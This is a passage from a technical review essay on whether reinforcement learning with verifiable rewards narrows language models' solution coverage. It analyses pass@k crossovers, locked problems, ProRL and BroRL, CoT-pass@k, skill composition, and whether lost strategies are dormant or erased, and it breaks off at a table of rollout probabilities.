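A crossover that a test fails to confirm may still be real. Yang estimates that the test at 16,000 tokens had only a 21 per cent chance of detecting ProRL's loss of coverage. Yang did not retest the 9-point gap on Minerva, which amounts to about 24 of the benchmark's 272 problems. Chance alone could explain that gap only if the two models got different results on more than half the problems. A token limit could still have contributed to the gap, as could the choice of a particularly large gap as the example.

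Yang also trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B in five ways, four using GRPO and one using supervised finetuning, and tested the resulting models on 3,000 new problems with up to 4,096 samples per problem. All four GRPO models fell behind the base model at around k = 200 and were still 10 to 17 problems behind at k = 4,096, but only one of these crossovers met the certification standard. The supervised model stayed ahead of the base model throughout and finished 24 problems ahead. Careful testing therefore still finds shrinkage in some small models, but it affects well under 1 per cent of problems in these runs and about 2 per cent in the certified public models.

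### A few problems that lock

Yang found that difficulty alone does not determine how RL affects a model's success on a problem, although crossovers are commonly explained by RL making easy problems easier and hard ones harder. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) places the loss among problems that the base model rarely solves. But the starting model for ProRL solved two AIME 2024 problems equally often, in 14 of 128 attempts, and after RL, ProRL solved one of them 105 times and the other not once. If the second problem's success rate had stayed the same, the chance of 128 failures would have been less than one in a million.

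For both DeepScaleR and ProRL, 33 of the 1,060 problems went from at least one success to none, while only about a dozen did the reverse. Yang calls the lost problems "locked" and shows that the crossovers disappear without them. This is partly true by definition, since removing every loss leaves only gains at k = 128. Yang's other test is more informative: the crossovers remained after removing the 33 hardest problems the base model had solved, regardless of how RL affected them. Other hard problems often became much easier, so the losses do not reflect a general decline on hard problems.

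Truncation and formatting do not explain why the problems were locked, since over 99 per cent of the answers ended normally with a boxed result. Top-p sampling might have explained it, so Yang took 22 locked problems from an earlier ProRL test and drew thousands more samples, about half of them without the top-p cut-off. Thirteen of the problems still had no correct answer in 4,352 attempts. Even when Yang supplied the opening of a correct solution, the model rarely finished it correctly.

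The models kept giving the same wrong answer. On the locked competition problems, a single wrong answer accounted for 51 to 58 per cent of attempts, compared with 32 per cent on equally hard problems that had not locked. Yang's explanation is that the effect of sharpening a distribution depends on how the errors are spread. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 10 per cent of the time. If all its errors are the same wrong answer, squaring the probabilities and rescaling them reduces the correct answer to 1.2 per cent. If the errors are spread evenly over 90 different answers, the same operation raises it to 53 per cent. In about half of the locked cases, the repeated answer had already been the base model's most common mistake, as this explanation predicts. In the other half, the models repeated a different wrong answer after RL, so amplifying the base model's most common mistake cannot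 be the whole cause.

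## When does RL produce behaviour the base model practically never shows?

RL can reinforce only what appears in a rollout, but it can produce a long answer that the base model practically never gives by strengthening the answer's steps separately. Suppose a solution needs five unusual steps and the base model takes each one 5 per cent of the time. It completes the solution about three times in ten million attempts. If training on easier problems reinforces each step until its probability is 90 per cent, the model completes the solution in 59 per cent of attempts. RL has only reweighted the steps, but the trained model regularly gives an answer that the base model almost never produces. Critics of the reweighting view argue that something like this happens in practice.

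### Longer training

Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, suspected that earlier experiments had stopped too soon and covered too few subjects. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that had already learned to reason from a stronger model's solutions, on a diverse mix of tasks. They used a KL penalty and periodically reset its reference model. The trained model had a higher pass@k than the starting model over a wide range of k, including on some tasks where the starting model failed however many attempts it made. The gain depended strongly on how competent the starting model was at the task and how long training lasted.

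Mathematics fits this account less well. As described earlier, Yang found that ProRL fell behind its starting model when both had many attempts, and Wu and colleagues found that ProRL's second version had lost more solutions than it had gained. Four of ProRL's developers co-wrote Wu and colleagues' paper, so that finding does not come from a rival team. A model can learn tasks it used to fail and still lose more solutions elsewhere than it gains.

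ProRL also stopped improving. In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) started with the second version of ProRL after 3,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science, instruction following and logic puzzles. They continued training in separate runs with the original 16 rollouts per prompt and with 512. The table shows average scores for single attempts. The last row comes from NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL*. The developers wrote both accounts.

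| Further training | Rollouts per prompt | Hours | Mathematics | Programming | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 0 | 61.7 | 52.0 | 61.3 |
| 535 steps | 16 | 134 | 62.0 | 52.7 | 61.5 |
| 134 steps | 512 | 123 | 62.9 | 53.5 | 62.8 |
| 419 steps | 512 | 394 | 63.7 | 56.6 | 63.4 |

Larger groups scored slightly higher in slightly less time. Across more than 10,000 test problems, their average advantage at equal computing time was 0.33 percentage points. The best scores took almost three times as long as the 16-rollout run. These results suggest that the training recipe partly caused the plateau. They do not show that BroRL can solve problems its starting model could not, because the evaluation covered only single attempts.

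Their explanation concerns correct answers that a batch happens to miss. They treat each answer as a single token and show that one update changes the total probability of correct tokens by the sum of three terms. Two of them, from sampled tokens, are never negative. The third is proportional to

$$S\left(Q_+U_- - Q_-U_+\right)$$

where S is the probability-weighted reward of the sampled tokens, and Q₊ and Q₋ are the total probabilities of correct and wrong tokens. U₊ and U₋ are the sums of squared probabilities over the correct and wrong tokens that the batch missed. When S is positive, the update pushes missed tokens down, including correct ones. A token with a probability of 1 per cent is missing from 85 per cent of groups of 16 but only 0.6 per cent of groups of 512, so the third term shrinks as groups grow.

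Larger groups reduce sampling noise, but they don't remove the advantage of answers that are already common. In the three-answer example used earlier, the rare correct answer B lost probability to the common correct answer A even with exact averages, which are equivalent to an unlimited number of rollouts. In a simulation with very large groups, no correct token lost probability, which the researchers take as a sign that enough exploration lets RL gain new knowledge without losing old knowledge. However, almost all the correct tokens in their simulation start out equally likely.

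### Does pass@k reward lucky guesses?

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64 per cent chance of including the right one. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) therefore warns against treating success over many samples as a perfect measure of reasoning. If base models guess more often than RL models, pass@k at large k overstates what the base models can do.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from AIME 2024, a problem about a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola. The pretrained Qwen2.5-32B treated the rhombus as a square and misplaced the point where its diagonals cross, but still got the correct answer, 480. Ordinary pass@k counts this as a success.

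Their alternative, CoT-pass@k, uses the same estimator as pass@k but counts a sample as a success only if its answer is correct and its chain of thought, the reasoning written before the answer, is sound. If a model reaches the right answer to a problem in ten of 1,024 attempts, always through faulty reasoning, its pass@1024 on that problem is 100 per cent and its CoT-pass@1024 is zero.

Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, an RL model that other developers had trained from it on 17,000 mathematics problems. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the RL model and sometimes overtook it, as in Yue and colleagues' experiments. On CoT-pass@k, the RL model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The gap was larger on AIME 2025, which was released after the base model's training cutoff, so the base model could not have memorised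 its answers.

The RL model had less of an advantage on the other benchmarks. On MATH500 and AMC23, the base model solved most problems with sound reasoning given enough attempts, and on Minerva RL brought no improvement. Wen and colleagues also tested Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, whose starting model had already learned from a stronger model's reasoning. On the AIME tests, the two models showed no distinct gap at large k, even on CoT-pass@k. In programming, where a working program is much harder to guess than a maths answer, AceReason-7B beat its starting model at large k on most versions of LiveCodeBench. Skywork-OR1-7B beat the same starting model on version 6, the only version on which Wen and colleagues compared them.

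### How far can the judge be trusted?

The new metric is only as reliable as the judgement of which solutions are sound. Wen and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, to check each solution three times. They report results for solutions that passed at least one, at least two, or all three checks. Requiring all three passes would cut a false acceptance rate of 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent if errors were independent, but the real reduction is probably smaller because the same model tends to repeat its mistakes.

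False acceptances cannot easily explain the RL model's lead, because they mostly help the base model. Suppose the base model reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning 20 times, and the judge wrongly accepts 5 per cent of such solutions. The judge then has a 64 per cent chance of accepting at least one, which is enough for the problem to count as solved.

False rejections are the more serious concern. The judge is instructed to look for errors that include missing steps and incomplete justification. A pretrained model may therefore fail with a terse but valid solution, while an RL model passes because it spells everything out. To check for this, Wen and colleagues read cases in which the base model had a few correct answers but no accepted solution, and they agreed with the judge that the errors were serious. This makes the AIME result more credible, although a check by people who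 know the judge's verdict and stated reasons is not fully independent.

Yue and colleagues' manual checks suggest the opposite. Human readers are probably better judges, but those checks covered only six hard AIME 2024 problems, which the base model might have seen in training. The two results are also compatible, since a base model can occasionally produce a sound solution to each of most hard problems while the RL model solves a few more.

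Wen and colleagues offer a theorem on why rewarding answers improves reasoning. Let p be the share of solutions with sound reasoning, α the chance that sound reasoning leads to the right answer, and β the chance that unsound reasoning does. With large groups, the average GRPO advantages are

$$\text{sound: } \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \qquad \text{unsound: } \frac{-p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

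where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If p is 0.2, α is 0.9 and β is 0.1, these are +1.46 and −0.36. Sound reasoning therefore becomes more common whenever it succeeds more often than unsound reasoning. But this is an account of reweighting, since it assumes that sound solutions already appear in the rollouts. In Wen and colleagues' own DAPO run, sound reasoning began to spread within the first 20 steps, which also looks more like selection than discovery.

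After 400 steps of the same run, the policy gave correct answers almost every time on most of the problems it had mastered, but the median share of those correct answers with sound reasoning was only about 70 per cent. Groups in which every answer is correct provide no learning signal, so the verifier can no longer penalise the remaining errors in reasoning.

### Making unsolved problems solvable

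GRPO gets no learning signal from a problem when every rollout in the group fails. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* addresses this by adding a teacher model. At the start of each round, the current model attempts every training problem 256 times with each of three random seeds. The teacher then writes worked solutions to 20 to 43 problems that the model solves rarely or never. After supervised training on these solutions, the model is trained with GRPO on a set of problems chosen to include enough that it can sometimes solve. The researchers ran three such rounds on five models.

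The curriculum raised average pass@256 on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500 by 9.8 points over the starting models, whereas ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5 points. Across all five models, there were 538 cases in which a starting model failed a test problem in all 256 attempts, and the curriculum made 226 of them solvable. Since 350 cases were unsolved after training, the models must also have lost the ability to solve 38 that they could solve before.

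These gains cannot all be attributed to RL, because the experiment compares the starting model, ordinary RL and the full curriculum, but not a model trained only on the teacher's solutions. A model can learn a new method from a few dozen examples, or just learn to finish its answers properly.

Some of the starting scores may understate what the models could already do. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which Wen and colleagues trusted to judge mathematical reasoning, solved only 15.2 per cent of MATH500 at the first attempt here, and no AIME 2024 problems. A short token limit or a formatting problem seems a more natural explanation than a lack of mathematical ability. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the published pass@256 scores imply 53 unsolved problems, but the reported count is 86. The pretrained Qwen2.5-7B is probably the most informative case. The curriculum made 15 of its 50 unsolved problems solvable.

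### Composing known skills

Experiments with invented tasks give researchers better control over what a model knows beforehand. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) wrote 25 functions that transform strings, for instance by removing repeated letters, and gave them meaningless names. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict each function's output from its name alone. Then they ran GRPO on nested pairs of functions, rewarding only the correct final string, and tested the model on functions that had not appeared during RL.

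Accuracy on unseen chains of three functions rose from about 5 to 30 per cent, and on chains of four from 1 to 15 per cent. RL on single functions left accuracy on these longer chains near zero. Rejection finetuning, which samples solutions and trains the model to imitate the successful ones, also left it near zero, even when the training used nested pairs. The skill carried over to Countdown, a number puzzle, but only if the model had already learned the puzzle's basic operations.

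A model with an initial accuracy of 5 per cent might already have the skill and solve most of the problems given enough attempts, so Yuan and colleagues also compared pass@k. They report that RL greatly raised pass@k on difficult chains where the starting model scored near zero. On easier problems, RL mostly made existing successes more frequent. They argue that benchmarks with a mix of difficulties can therefore hide new skills.

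But Llama had probably seen plenty of nested functions in pretraining. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) avoided this uncertainty by pretraining a small model from scratch on an artificial grammar whose rules replace one letter with several, or several with one. If "bc" can become "a" and "ae" can become "c", the model can reduce "bae" to "bc" and then to "a". The pretraining data contained only single replacements of this kind, in random sequences. In the RL stage, the model had to reduce a long string to one letter within 256 tokens, and the reward depended only on the format and the final letter.

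On harder problems, reducing the string one rule at a time takes too many tokens. Given 1,024 attempts at each of 80 test problems, the pretrained model solved 14, but none of the 32 at the two hardest levels. After RL, the model solved problems at both levels within 16 attempts. It did so by combining steps, such as going straight from "bae" to "a". These shortcuts began to spread after about 5,000 training iterations and were more common than single replacements by about iteration 12,500, so most of the change would not have appeared in a shorter run.

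RL could get started because the pretrained model solved half of the easiest problems at least once in 64 attempts, and problems at that level made up 60 per cent of the training set. The two hardest levels did not appear in training. The model found shortcuts on problems it could solve and reused them on problems it previously could not, much as in the five-step example above.

Rejection finetuning improved faster at first but then levelled off. It also produced many shortcuts, but most of them broke the rules. Abdulsalam and colleagues explain the difference by looking at any feature of a solution, such as a particular shortcut. If n of G rollouts succeed, k₊ successes contain the feature and k₋ failures contain it, GRPO pushes the feature up or down according to the sign of

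$$\frac{k_+}{n} - \frac{k_-}{G-n}$$

Suppose two of four rollouts succeed, and an invalid shortcut appears in one success and both failures. The shortcut's rate among successes minus its rate among failures is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so GRPO makes the shortcut less likely. Rejection finetuning trains only on the successes, so it reinforces the shortcut along with the useful steps.

The pretraining data also mattered, since few shortcuts emerged unless it contained runs of consecutive reductions. When Abdulsalam and colleagues kept the number of reductions the same but scattered them, RL did much worse.

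They then repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, a much larger model pretrained on ordinary text, using logic circuits that it had to simplify within 128 tokens. Supervised training taught it to remove one logic gate at a time. It then solved 39 of 40 circuits that fitted the limit, but rarely solved longer ones, even in 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 circuits at four increasing levels of difficulty, with 16 attempts per circuit, and every intermediate step was valid. It also applied a related shortcut that training had never required in 7 of 9 suitable circuits. It never applied a structurally different shortcut, although 11 circuits allowed it.

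### Where RL fails to combine skills

Other experiments show that RL often fails to teach a model to combine skills it has only learned separately. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models learned to solve single algebra problems and then went through RL on chains of three to five. RL helped a lot if supervised training had included chains of two, and otherwise not at all. This conflicts with Yuan and colleagues' result, unless Llama had already learned the idea of composition in pretraining.

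*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) supports the view that RL needs some initial ability to build on. On chains of four string functions, models trained with RL alone stayed below 3 per cent accuracy. Supervised training on compositions brought a model to about 40 per cent, and RL then raised it to about 50 per cent with half as many training tokens in total.

The choice of training problems also matters. *OMEGA* (2025) found that RL on separate mathematical skills produced large gains on those skills but did not reliably help with problems that combined them. *Composition-RL* (2026) instead trained on pairs of mathematics problems, joined so that solving the second required the answer to the first. On chains of three problems, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 69 per cent accuracy, compared with 40 per cent after RL on the original problems. A 30-billion-parameter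 model reached 78 per cent, compared with 58. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks helps with individual skills more than training on individual skills helps with combined tasks.

### What the disagreement is about

Much of the dispute depends on what counts as new behaviour. Yuan and colleagues count a combination of old skills if it solves problems that were previously out of reach. By that standard, their results and those of Abdulsalam and colleagues are strong evidence that RL can produce new behaviour. The evidence is weak under a stricter standard that requires a strategy that is not a combination of known parts. *OMEGA* found near-zero accuracy in most settings that required a new kind of solution. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) found the same for simulated objects with unfamiliar kinds of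 motion, even though its models could combine the skills they had learned.

The circuit and grammar experiments are also difficult to interpret because their hard problems are hard only under a token limit. A model that can remove gates one at a time might solve a long circuit if it had enough tokens to write out every step. RL taught the model a shorter method, which is a real and useful change in behaviour, but it didn't necessarily enable the model to solve problems it could never have solved otherwise.

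Researchers also need to decide how many failures show that a behaviour is practically absent. At the 95 per cent confidence level, a model that fails all 256 attempts at a problem could still have a success rate as high as 1.2 per cent, and one that fails all 1,024 attempts could have a rate as high as 0.3 per cent. Training draws far more samples than these tests. The 535 additional ProRL steps alone took about 10 million rollouts, spread over many prompts. A behaviour that never appears in a test of the base model may still appear often enough in training for RL to reinforce it.

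Longer training has had mixed results. In Yue and colleagues' run on 2,000 competition problems, pass@256 fell as training continued, whereas ProRL reported that longer training on varied tasks extended what the model could solve. Experiments on open models with up to 32 billion parameters show that RL can turn known steps into solutions the starting model practically never gives, but often fails to do so. These experiments don't show how much RL contributed to the frontier systems that had proved long-open theorems by late 2026. Measuring that would require comparing such a system with its own base model over many samples.

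The order of training also matters, both within RL and before it. Abdulsalam and colleagues' model learned from problems it could sometimes solve, and the curriculum experiment used a teacher to create more of them. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) compared two ways of training the same pretraining checkpoint. In one, supervised finetuning raised pass@32 considerably, and RL then lowered it slightly. In the other, RL applied directly to the checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32. The same algorithm can therefore appear to extend a model's abilities or only sharpen them, depending on which earlier model serves as the base.

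## Are the missing behaviours erased, or just never started?

A policy can stop using a strategy because it can no longer carry the strategy out, or because it no longer begins it. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, separate these cases by splitting the probability of solving problem x with strategy b into two factors:

$$\pi(\text{solve via } b \mid x) = \pi(b \mid x)\ \times\ \pi(\text{valid completion} \mid x, b)$$

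A strategy's success rate depends on how often the policy begins it, called access, and how often the policy then completes it, called execution. Suppose a strategy produces a correct answer in one sample out of 1,000. If the policy begins it once in 500 attempts and then completes it half the time, supplying the first step would raise the success rate to 50 per cent. If the policy begins it half the time and then completes it once in 500, the same help would raise the rate only to 0.2 per cent, and the policy would have to relearn the remaining steps. Pass@k is the same in both cases, so a developer cannot use it to determine which repair is needed.

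### Counting every solution to a puzzle

In Countdown, the model must combine a few given numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. With the numbers 4, 5, 7 and 9 and a target of 24, both 4 × 7 + 5 − 9 and 4 × 9 − 5 − 7 work. The puzzles are small enough for a program to list every solution. Zhou and Li's solver treats solutions that differ only in the order of terms as the same, then groups them into "entrance families" by their first number and operation. Both solutions above belong to the family "4 ×", and other families for this puzzle include "7 ×" and "5 −". The 150 test puzzles averaged 2.5 families each. Coverage here means the share of all solutions that appear at least once in 320 samples.

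Zhou and Li studied two training runs. In the first, they trained the purely pretrained Qwen2.5-3B using PPO with no KL penalty. PPO is an older relative of GRPO that estimates the baseline with a second network instead of a group of rollouts. The second run is a public series of GRPO checkpoints that started from the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-3B. When testing these checkpoints, they dropped 15 puzzles that might have been in the training data.

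| Checkpoint | pass@1 | pass@64 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, before RL | 0.1% | 7.6% | 9.7% |
| PPO, step 50 | 5.1% | 50.0% | 33.7% |
| PPO, step 275 | 28.5% | 37.6% | 11.1% |
| GRPO, step 25 | 12.1% | 63.3% | 46.7% |
| GRPO, step 450 | 42.9% | 57.0% | 26.8% |

Coverage fell by 67 per cent in the PPO run and by 43 per cent in the GRPO run, counting from an early checkpoint in each case. Against the untrained model, the final PPO policy actually covers slightly more. Fewer than 3 per cent of the untrained model's outputs had a valid format, so coverage rose while the model learned the format and fell afterwards. What the policy lost is variety that had surfaced in the first 50 steps. (The paper's text says that accuracy rose more than fiftyfold after step 50, but its own table shows a rise of less than sixfold.)

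On the 58 puzzles that the policy solved at both step 50 and step 275, coverage fell from 56.4 to 28.6 per cent, so a failure to solve hard puzzles does not fully explain the drop.

### Where the probability went

Zhou and Li located the loss by comparing how probable each token in the solver's correct solutions was under an early and a late checkpoint. Between steps 25 and 275 of the PPO run, tokens before the first operation lost an average of 4.50 nats of log-probability, making them about 90 times less likely. Later tokens lost 0.28 nats, making them 1.3 times less likely. In the GRPO run, the losses were 8.08 and 0.71 nats. The loss per token before the first operation was therefore 16 times as large as for later tokens in the PPO run, and 11 times as large in the GRPO run.

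These ratios somewhat overstate the contrast because the opening is only about two tokens long. Over whole solutions, the PPO losses were 8.5 nats before the first operation and 3.1 after it. The solver's text also seems to have been unusual for the model in ways unrelated to strategy. The late GRPO checkpoint gave the solver's opening tokens a typical probability of one in three million, even though its own correct answers still covered 57 per cent of the families.

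A second test avoids this problem. Zhou and Li gave the model a short opening such as "Let me try: 4 *" and counted how often it then reached a valid solution within that family.

| Supplied opening | PPO, step 50 | PPO, step 275 | GRPO, step 25 | GRPO, step 450 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9% | 1.8% | 5.6% | 10.4% |
| First number and operation | 11.3% | 21.2% | 13.1% | 18.8% |
| Complete first calculation | 10.2% | 27.6% | 14.3% | 22.5% |

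Part of the jump from 1.8 to 21.2 per cent is automatic, because the opening chooses the family for the model and leaves few ways to continue. Of the arithmetic paths that remain, 7.0 per cent reach the target, so the late policy did about three times as well as random choice. It also did almost twice as well as the policy at step 50, so RL had made the model better at finishing these solutions while making it less likely to start them. But the late policy still failed on most attempts, and on puzzles with four numbers it succeeded only 4.9 per cent of the time, against 1.3 per cent for random choice.

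The best evidence that a policy can retain strategies it no longer starts comes from 28 strategy families that it entered at least 5 per cent of the time at step 50 but never in 320 samples at step 275. When given the opening, the late policy completed them 52.9 per cent of the time, compared with 47.5 per cent at step 50 and 11.5 per cent for blind choice. In a broader set of 276 families that the late policy never entered, it completed 8.7 per cent. The late policy could therefore still complete strategies it had once used regularly, but there is little sign of hidden skill at those it had hardly used.

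Another 33 puzzles seemed lost because the policy solved them at step 50 but not once in 2,048 samples per puzzle at step 275. When Zhou and Li inserted a workable opening into the model's own failed attempts, 22.7 per cent of the continuations reached a correct answer. Restarting the attempts without a hint gave 11.7 per cent, so about half of the recovery needed no information about strategy. In free sampling, the step-275 policy had produced no readable answers to these puzzles, so some of the apparent loss was a failure to finish in the right format.

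### What brought the variety back

If the openings are what is missing, changing the start of the reasoning should restore variety. Zhou and Li tried seven interventions on the final PPO policy, tuning them on 50 puzzles and testing them on the other 100 with 64 samples each.

| Intervention | pass@1 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.8% | 11.1% |
| Prompt that asks for a different method | 28.2% | 12.5% |
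| Forced change of first operation | 28.6% | 10.4% |
| Temperature 1.0 instead of 0.7 | 26.4% | 12.7% |
| Step-50 logits mixed into the final answer only | 26.9% | 10.5% |
| Step-50 logits mixed into the reasoning | 27.7% | 12.4% |
| Late layers interpolated with step 50 | 30.5% | 15.2% |
| Half the samples from step 50 | 16.1% | 21.1% |

Layer interpolation sets every weight in layers 20 to 28 to the midpoint between its values at steps 50 and 275. It raised coverage by a relative 37 per cent with no sign of a loss in accuracy (95 per cent interval for the change in pass@1: −0.9 to +6.5 points). Drawing half the samples from the step-50 checkpoint restored more variety but lowered accuracy by 12 points. Both methods require a checkpoint saved before the narrowing, and both have precedents. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) interpolated early and late supervised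 checkpoints, and *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) gained 4 to 19 points of pass@k by sampling from several checkpoints.

Zhou and Li conclude that surface changes fail and changes to early reasoning succeed, but their table only partly supports this. Mixing old logits into the reasoning, which they count as a success, added 1.3 points of coverage, while the prompt added 1.4 and the higher temperature 1.6. Only interpolation and checkpoint sampling did clearly better. More aggressive sampling also helped more than the table shows. At a temperature of 2.0, with a filter that removes tokens less than 5 per cent as likely as the top one, coverage over 320 samples rose from 10.8 to 19.4 per cent, while accuracy fell from 28.4 to 23.8. As in the temperature-matching test described earlier, the lost variety did not fully return.

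Zhou and Li also ran an experiment that needs no old checkpoint. They spread a fixed token budget evenly over all the openings that the solver had identified as workable. This found 7.7 points more of the solutions than ordinary sampling at step 275 and made no difference at step 50, as one would expect if RL had taken away access to the solutions. Outside puzzles, however, developers rarely have a list of workable openings.

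### Longer problems and other training recipes

No program can list every solution to an ordinary mathematics problem, so Zhou and Li used the first complete calculation in each answer as a stand-in for the entrance. They measured how varied it was over 64 samples per problem on six benchmarks, from school arithmetic to AIME 2024. These are the averages for 7-billion-parameter models:

| Model | pass@1 | pass@64 | Entropy of first calculation (nats) |
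|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, pretrained only | 37.9% | 75.4% | 1.06 |
| Qwen2.5 after RL (SimpleRL-Zoo) | 51.0% | 76.0% | 0.74 |
| Olmo 3, supervised finetuning | 44.7% | 78.1% | 1.19 |
| Olmo 3, then DPO | 50.8% | 78.4% | 1.27 |
| Olmo 3, then RLVR | 61.3% | 82.8% | 1.14 |

RL applied directly to the pretrained Qwen model cut the entropy of the first calculation by 30 per cent, and by 41 per cent at 14 billion parameters. Fewer mistakes can't explain the whole drop, because entropy also fell among correct answers on GSM8K, from 0.89 to 0.29. One GSM8K problem asks how many cookies someone baked last year, given how many are left now. The pretrained model worked backwards from the final number in 10 of its 59 correct answers. After RL, none of its 64 answers did this, and 53 set up the same equation.

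Zhou and Li then gave the RL model first calculations that the pretrained model had used but the RL model had not. The RL model went on to reach a valid solution 85.0 per cent of the time on GSM8K and 71.3 per cent on MATH500. This again looks like dormancy, but no solver can confirm that the model kept to the approach it was given rather than returning to its usual method.

In the Olmo 3 series, the first calculation stayed about as varied through all three stages. Zhou and Li take this as evidence that staged training avoids the narrowing. But the series begins after supervised finetuning, and Karouzos and colleagues found that Olmo 3 lost most of its variety during that finetuning. The figures show that RL need not narrow the first calculation further, but they don't measure how much of the base model's variety the whole pipeline kept.

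For a supervised baseline, Zhou and Li finetuned the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on solver-written Countdown solutions. Coverage was 70.9 per cent with up to four varied solutions per puzzle and 47.1 per cent with one, compared with 26.8 per cent for the late GRPO checkpoint. The supervised models were less accurate, at 33.3 and 12.0 per cent respectively against 42.9 per cent for GRPO, and they were trained on demonstrations that GRPO did not use. Starting GRPO from the four-solution model did not prevent entropy collapse, as token entropy fell to 0.085 nats after 500 steps.

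### Problems that stay locked

Yang identified locked problems, which the base model sometimes solved and the RL model never did. These are a harder test of whether the missing behaviours are only dormant. If the RL model just no longer starts the right solution, giving it the beginning of one should let it finish.

Yang selected nine problems that met two criteria. ProRL had persistently failed them in a separate evaluation with a 16,000-token limit, and the base model produced a complete correct solution to each in a fresh batch of 256 samples. ProRL then received the opening of that solution, cut to different lengths, and wrote 32 continuations for each length. The two longest lengths included only eight of the problems.

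| Tokens of correct solution supplied | Correct continuations |
|---|---|
| 8, 32 or 128 | 0 of 288 at each length |
| 512 | 2 of 288 (0.7%) |
| 2,048 | 6 of 256 (2.3%) |
| 4,096 | 44 of 256 (17.2%) |

Even the last figure overstates the method's success, since 32 of the 44 successes came from a single problem. Five of the problems had no success at any length. Yang calls 4,096 tokens nearly the entire solution, but the median solution was 5,813 tokens long. The experiment also didn't test the base model by having it continue from the same text. The base model seldom solved these problems itself, so some of the failures may reflect the problems' difficulty rather than the effects of RL.

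The written reasoning suggests that DeepScaleR sometimes makes the decisive observation but fails to act on it. One locked competition problem asks for the volume of a cube after removing a region around each corner. Neighbouring regions overlap slightly, and a solver who ignores this gets 89/125 instead of 179/250. DeepScaleR gave 89/125 in 125 of 128 answers. In some of them it wrote that the regions share a point, or that 3/5 + 3/5 exceeds 1, and then argued its way back to 89/125.

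This conflicts with the simplest reading of the Countdown results, in which naming the first operation is enough. One difference is the amount of work left after the opening. A Countdown solution needs only 6 to 10 more tokens, while Yang's problems may need thousands, and the model can return to the familiar answer at any step. Zhou and Li saw a mild version of this in puzzles with four numbers, where the late policy's advantage over the early one shrank as more of the calculation remained. They describe execution as a second bottleneck on long problems. But length cannot be the whole explanation, because the RL model did well with unfamiliar first calculations on GSM8K and MATH500. In Yang's experiment, the model had settled on a wrong answer to the problem, so a supplied opening had to move the model away from that answer as well as start a new method.

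In Yang's own training runs, RL made this outcome more likely than supervised finetuning did. Starting from the same base model, GRPO reduced the average number of distinct answers per problem from 18.2 to between 4.0 and 4.4, and supervised finetuning to 8.6. Seven problems remained solvable after supervised finetuning but not after any of the four GRPO runs. On one of them, about a probability bound, the base model gave the right answer once in 256 attempts and the supervised model 39 times. None of the four GRPO models gave it, and more than 80 per cent of their answers used a tempting but wrong approximation.

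### How much is dormant?

Failure to elicit a behaviour by prompting, as Huang and colleagues reported late in training, is poor evidence that the behaviour has been erased. In Countdown, asking the model for a different method barely helped, but supplying the opening of a solution that used one worked better. A strategy can therefore remain intact even when instructions fail to elicit it.

Quick relearning also suggests that some missing behaviours are not erased. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026), a study of supervised finetuning, mathematical skill lost in further training returned after brief training on chat responses unrelated to mathematics, which could hardly have retaught it. In RL, partial losses are common and often repairable. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) rechecked problems on which every rollout had once been correct in *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, and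 some rollouts were wrong in 269 of 1,275 checks. Returning to such problems during training, which is similar to the replay method described earlier, improved retention. But repair can also harm performance on other problems. In *ReSI-Math* (2026), retraining on one problem raised success on it from 11 to 16 out of 16 rollouts but cut success on a related group of problems from 64 to 23 out of 64.

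The evidence that missing behaviours are dormant rather than erased is strong for short tasks and for strategies the policy used regularly before dropping them. It is reasonably good for alternative ways of solving ordinary mathematics problems that the model still gets right. For long problems where RL has locked in a wrong answer, the evidence favours a deeper loss, but it comes from only nine problems and one small model, which is too little to tell whether the ability is gone or always overridden. All of these experiments used puzzles or mathematics, with models of at most 14 billion parameters. Nobody has run the equivalent test on habits such as asking for clarification or declining a request.

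## How does a narrowed model limit the feedback that could correct it later?

On-policy RL scores only what appears in the rollouts, so it can't reward a good alternative or penalise a bad behaviour that the model never samples. For ordinary RL, it hardly matters whether a missing behaviour is dormant or erased, because neither is scored.

### How often does a rare behaviour appear?

If each rollout shows a behaviour with probability p, the chance that at least one of G rollouts shows it is 1 − (1 − p)ᴳ.

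| Probability per rollout | 8 rollouts | 32 rollouts | 512 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 57% | 97% | almost 100% |
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 28% | 99% |
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 3.2% | 40% |

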